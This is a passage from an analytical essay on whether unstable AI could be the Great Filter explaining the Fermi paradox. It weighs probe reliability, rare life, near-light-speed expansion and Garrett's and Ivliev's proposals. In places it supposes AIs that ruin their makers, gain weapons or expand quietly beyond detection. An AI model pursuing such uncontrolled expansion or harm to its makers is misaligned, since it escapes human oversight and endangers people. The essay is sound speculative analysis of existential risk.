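Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the problem, but he argues that they would not want to. Greater accuracy means more checking, more rejected parts and slower copying, and mortal makers prefer results they will live to see. Even without errors, his probes would need about 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, and he puts the longest plausible lifespan of intelligent aliens at a few thousand years. To explain the absence of visible expansion, this argument about motives has to apply to everyone who could build such probes. It is especially weak for an AI, which need not die of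 old age and might care a great deal about the distant future.

Error-correcting codes are the usual way to fix copying errors in the probe's instructions. Suppose the instructions contain ten billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in each generation. An unprotected copy would pick up about 10,000 errors per generation. If the probe kept three copies and restored each bit by majority vote, it would average about 0.03 errors per generation. With seven copies, it would average one error in almost three trillion generations, as long as errors in different copies were independent.

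Error-correcting codes are not enough on their own, because the errors Kowald describes occur in the machinery and leave the software unchanged. But a worn probe can avoid building a worse copy of itself by applying the same principle to its parts, measuring each new one against the blueprint instead of against its own version. It could use the wavelength of light from a given kind of atom as a ruler, since that wavelength is the same at every star. Machinists already make surfaces flatter than the tools they started with by grinding three plates against one another in turn.

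The same codes would protect an AI's goals against random damage, such as a bit flipped by a decaying atom, but not against Raiden's kind of instability, because they would preserve a deliberately changed goal as faithfully as the original.

*A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), by a practising metallurgist and published on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, raises a more basic difficulty. A probe would have to make every one of its parts from local material, and its own materials would have to survive journeys of 10,000 years or more. The metallurgist asks how it could make electrical insulation without organic compounds, and whether a probe that could bring no ready-made parts from home would become too heavy to launch. These questions are open, but if they have no answer, Turchin's simple probes are impossible and Raiden no longer has to explain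 their absence. But then healthy AIs cannot spread by such probes either, and their absence gives no reason to think that any AI has crashed.

### Escaping the crash and surviving it

A fast probe would soon be beyond the reach of the AI's self-destruction, unless that destruction could spread between stars. If it could, we would need to explain why we don't see the destruction spreading through space.

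A crash after the probes have arrived is no better an explanation. In his popular summary of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg points out that a civilization that has spread everywhere is unlikely to die out everywhere, even if it collapses in some places.

The AI's surviving makers are another problem for the late-crash claim because, in Turchin's view, they could settle space without any strong AI. If one in a thousand ruined civilizations left survivors who eventually expanded, 100,000 such civilizations would produce about a hundred expansions, and the chance of seeing none would be about 4 in 10^44.

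Survivors would have plenty of time. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) estimates that probes travelling at a tenth of light speed could cover the Galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, and reports that the astronomer Michael Hart put the upper limit at 2 million. A civilization that took another million years to recover would still finish spreading early in the Galaxy's history. Its members might also know what had ruined their ancestors and avoid repeating it. But they might lack the easily mined fuels and metals that the first civilization had used up, which could keep some survivors, though hardly all of them, from ever rebuilding industry.

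### Rare life

The late-crash claim needs all these escape routes to stay closed in almost every case. An empty Galaxy needs nothing of the kind.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use a simple example to show how overconfidence creates the Fermi paradox. They multiply nine unknown factors to get the chance that a star produces a civilization, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 expected civilizations, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But sampling each factor from its whole range gives an empty galaxy about 21% of the time, because a few of the factors may be very small.

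They then did the same with the Drake equation, using ranges that reflect current knowledge. The average estimate was 27 million detectable civilizations in the Galaxy, but the median was only 0.32. Before they accounted for the absence of visible aliens, the chance that humanity is alone was 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Accounting for it raised the chance to 53–99.6% for the Galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe, depending on which observations they used.

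The absence of visible alien expansion lowers the estimate of every factor in the Drake equation, but it lowers the least certain ones most. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord took into account that nobody has settled this part of the Galaxy, their median estimate for the share of suitable planets with life fell about 10^37-fold, while their median estimate for the lifetime of a civilization stayed at about a million years. They conclude that this absence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

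This result depends on how little anyone knows about the origin of life. The analysis allows the rate at which life begins to vary so widely that one standard deviation covers 50 powers of ten. Narrowing the uncertainty about all the early steps to less than seven powers of ten could change the conclusion. Finding life that began independently on another planet would greatly reduce that uncertainty and make a future filter, including unstable AI, more plausible.

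### Expansion too fast to see coming

Aliens might also be expanding so close to the speed of light that their machines would arrive soon after the first visible sign of them. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* calculated that an expansion at 99.9% of light speed would cross the whole Galaxy and arrive only about 100 years after its own light.

Consider all the places from which light that set out at a given moment could have reached Earth by now. They fill a sphere whose radius is the speed of light c multiplied by the time since then. Machines that set out at the same moment with speed v could have arrived only from a smaller sphere inside it. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the share of places from which the light has arrived and the machines have not is

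1 − (v/c)³

If alien machines spread at half of light speed, they would not yet have reached Earth from 88% of the starting points, in space and time, whose light could have reached it. The share falls to 49% at 80% of light speed and 3% at 99%. People can look at the sky only from a planet that such machines haven't taken apart, so if the aliens expand fast enough, people should expect to see nothing until shortly before the machines arrive.

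This idea competes with the late-crash claim, because it attributes the silence to AIs that do not crash. Another commenter replied that it does not remove the puzzle. If expansion were common, civilizations that see an empty sky would mostly arise early, before others had taken the available planets. Many stars with habitable planets are billions of years older than the Sun, so humanity seems late. Turchin made much the same objection to a similar suggestion under Raiden's post.

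### AI disasters, quiet probes and brief signals

Michael Garrett's 2024 proposal is the published theory closest to Raiden's. Garrett thinks that civilizations everywhere would develop AI while they still live on one planet, because AI is mainly a problem of computing and data, whereas space travel is limited by energy and materials.

Garrett compared his theory with the number of civilizations sending radio signals now, which is only one or two if civilizations are short-lived. Lasting probes are a much harder test, because they accumulate after their makers have gone. His optimistic values for the Drake equation imply one new technical civilization per century, or about 100 million in ten billion years. Even if most of those arose too late for their probes to have reached Earth, tens of millions would remain. For an even chance that none of the 100 million launched lasting probes, the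 probability q that any given one did so would have to be below about 7 in a billion.

A year later, Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, gave a different answer to the same silence. Here civilizations may last for eons, but they soon move on to technology that humans cannot detect. If a civilization's technology improves exponentially at a rate α (alpha), the time for which a given kind of signal stays detectable is

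τ = ln(K_max/K_min) / α

K_min and K_max are the levels of technology at which the signal becomes detectable and then undetectable. Garrett takes K_max to be a million times K_min, which makes the logarithm about 14. A civilization whose technology doubles every 100 years is then detectable for about 2,000 years. This falls to 100 years if its technology doubles every five years, and to about 20 if a self-improving AI doubles it every year. The model explains missing signals better than missing machines, because a probe in the asteroid belt would still be there after its makers developed better technology.

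Nobody has looked very hard for such a probe. Kowald's evidence for the absence of probes was mainly that NASA's Dawn spacecraft had visited the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt and found none. The firmest observations concern civilizations that would be much easier to detect. One survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a preprint of June 2026, Sergey Ivliev argues that a cautious AI would expand with small, slow machines that copy themselves only a few times. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and one civilization could fill the region within its reach in about 10 million years. If such quiet probes are possible, some AIs may have launched them successfully without anybody on Earth noticing, and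 q could be much larger than the earlier calculation allowed.

Ivliev also discusses a 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov, in which civilizations hand their largest decisions to AI and the AI sees no rational point in a galactic empire. Ivliev replies that a single exception is enough to fill a region with probes, and that civilizations need not share values. The same difficulty applies to a theory in which every AI becomes unstable before it can expand.

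### Why this reveals little about an AI on Earth

A danger too weak to explain an empty Galaxy could still be very likely to ruin a single planet. With a crash risk of 0.2% × k in the worked model, 71% of AIs gain weapons and then crash, and 19% reach probes. Any single civilization would be foolish to accept those odds, but 100,000 civilizations facing them would produce about 19,000 sources of probes. An astronomer who saw no sign of alien expansion could infer that 100,000 nearby civilizations had not faced these odds, but not whether the odds were wrong or the civilizations had never existed.

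The shared trap shows how much depends on that second possibility. Keep the 10% chance of a trap, and suppose that somebody who has not yet looked at the sky thinks it equally likely that the Galaxy has produced 100,000 other civilizations with AI or none. If there are none, silence is certain. If there are 100,000, silence is practically impossible unless the trap exists. The overall chance of silence is therefore

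0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The trap exists in 0.10 of that 0.55, split evenly between a crowded galaxy and an empty one. Seeing an empty sky should therefore raise this person's belief in the trap from 10% to about 18%. Someone who was already 90% sure that the galaxy was empty should raise it only to 11%, while someone who was 99% sure that it was crowded should raise it to about 92%. Most of the disagreement about whether the silence is a warning about AI therefore comes from disagreement about how often life begins.

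Even the person who ends at 92% has learned only that something stops AIs from spreading visibly. The AIs might crash after the ruin of their makers, lack interest in other stars, or face some obstacle to building probes. We would see the same sky in each case, but the consequences for people on Earth would be very different.

Even if the filter comes early, self-improving AI could still be dangerous. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* includes an example in which a planet has a one-in-a-googol chance of producing intelligent life (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). A civilization that arose despite those odds would see no sign of other civilizations, and it might still have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving the arrival of self-improving AI.
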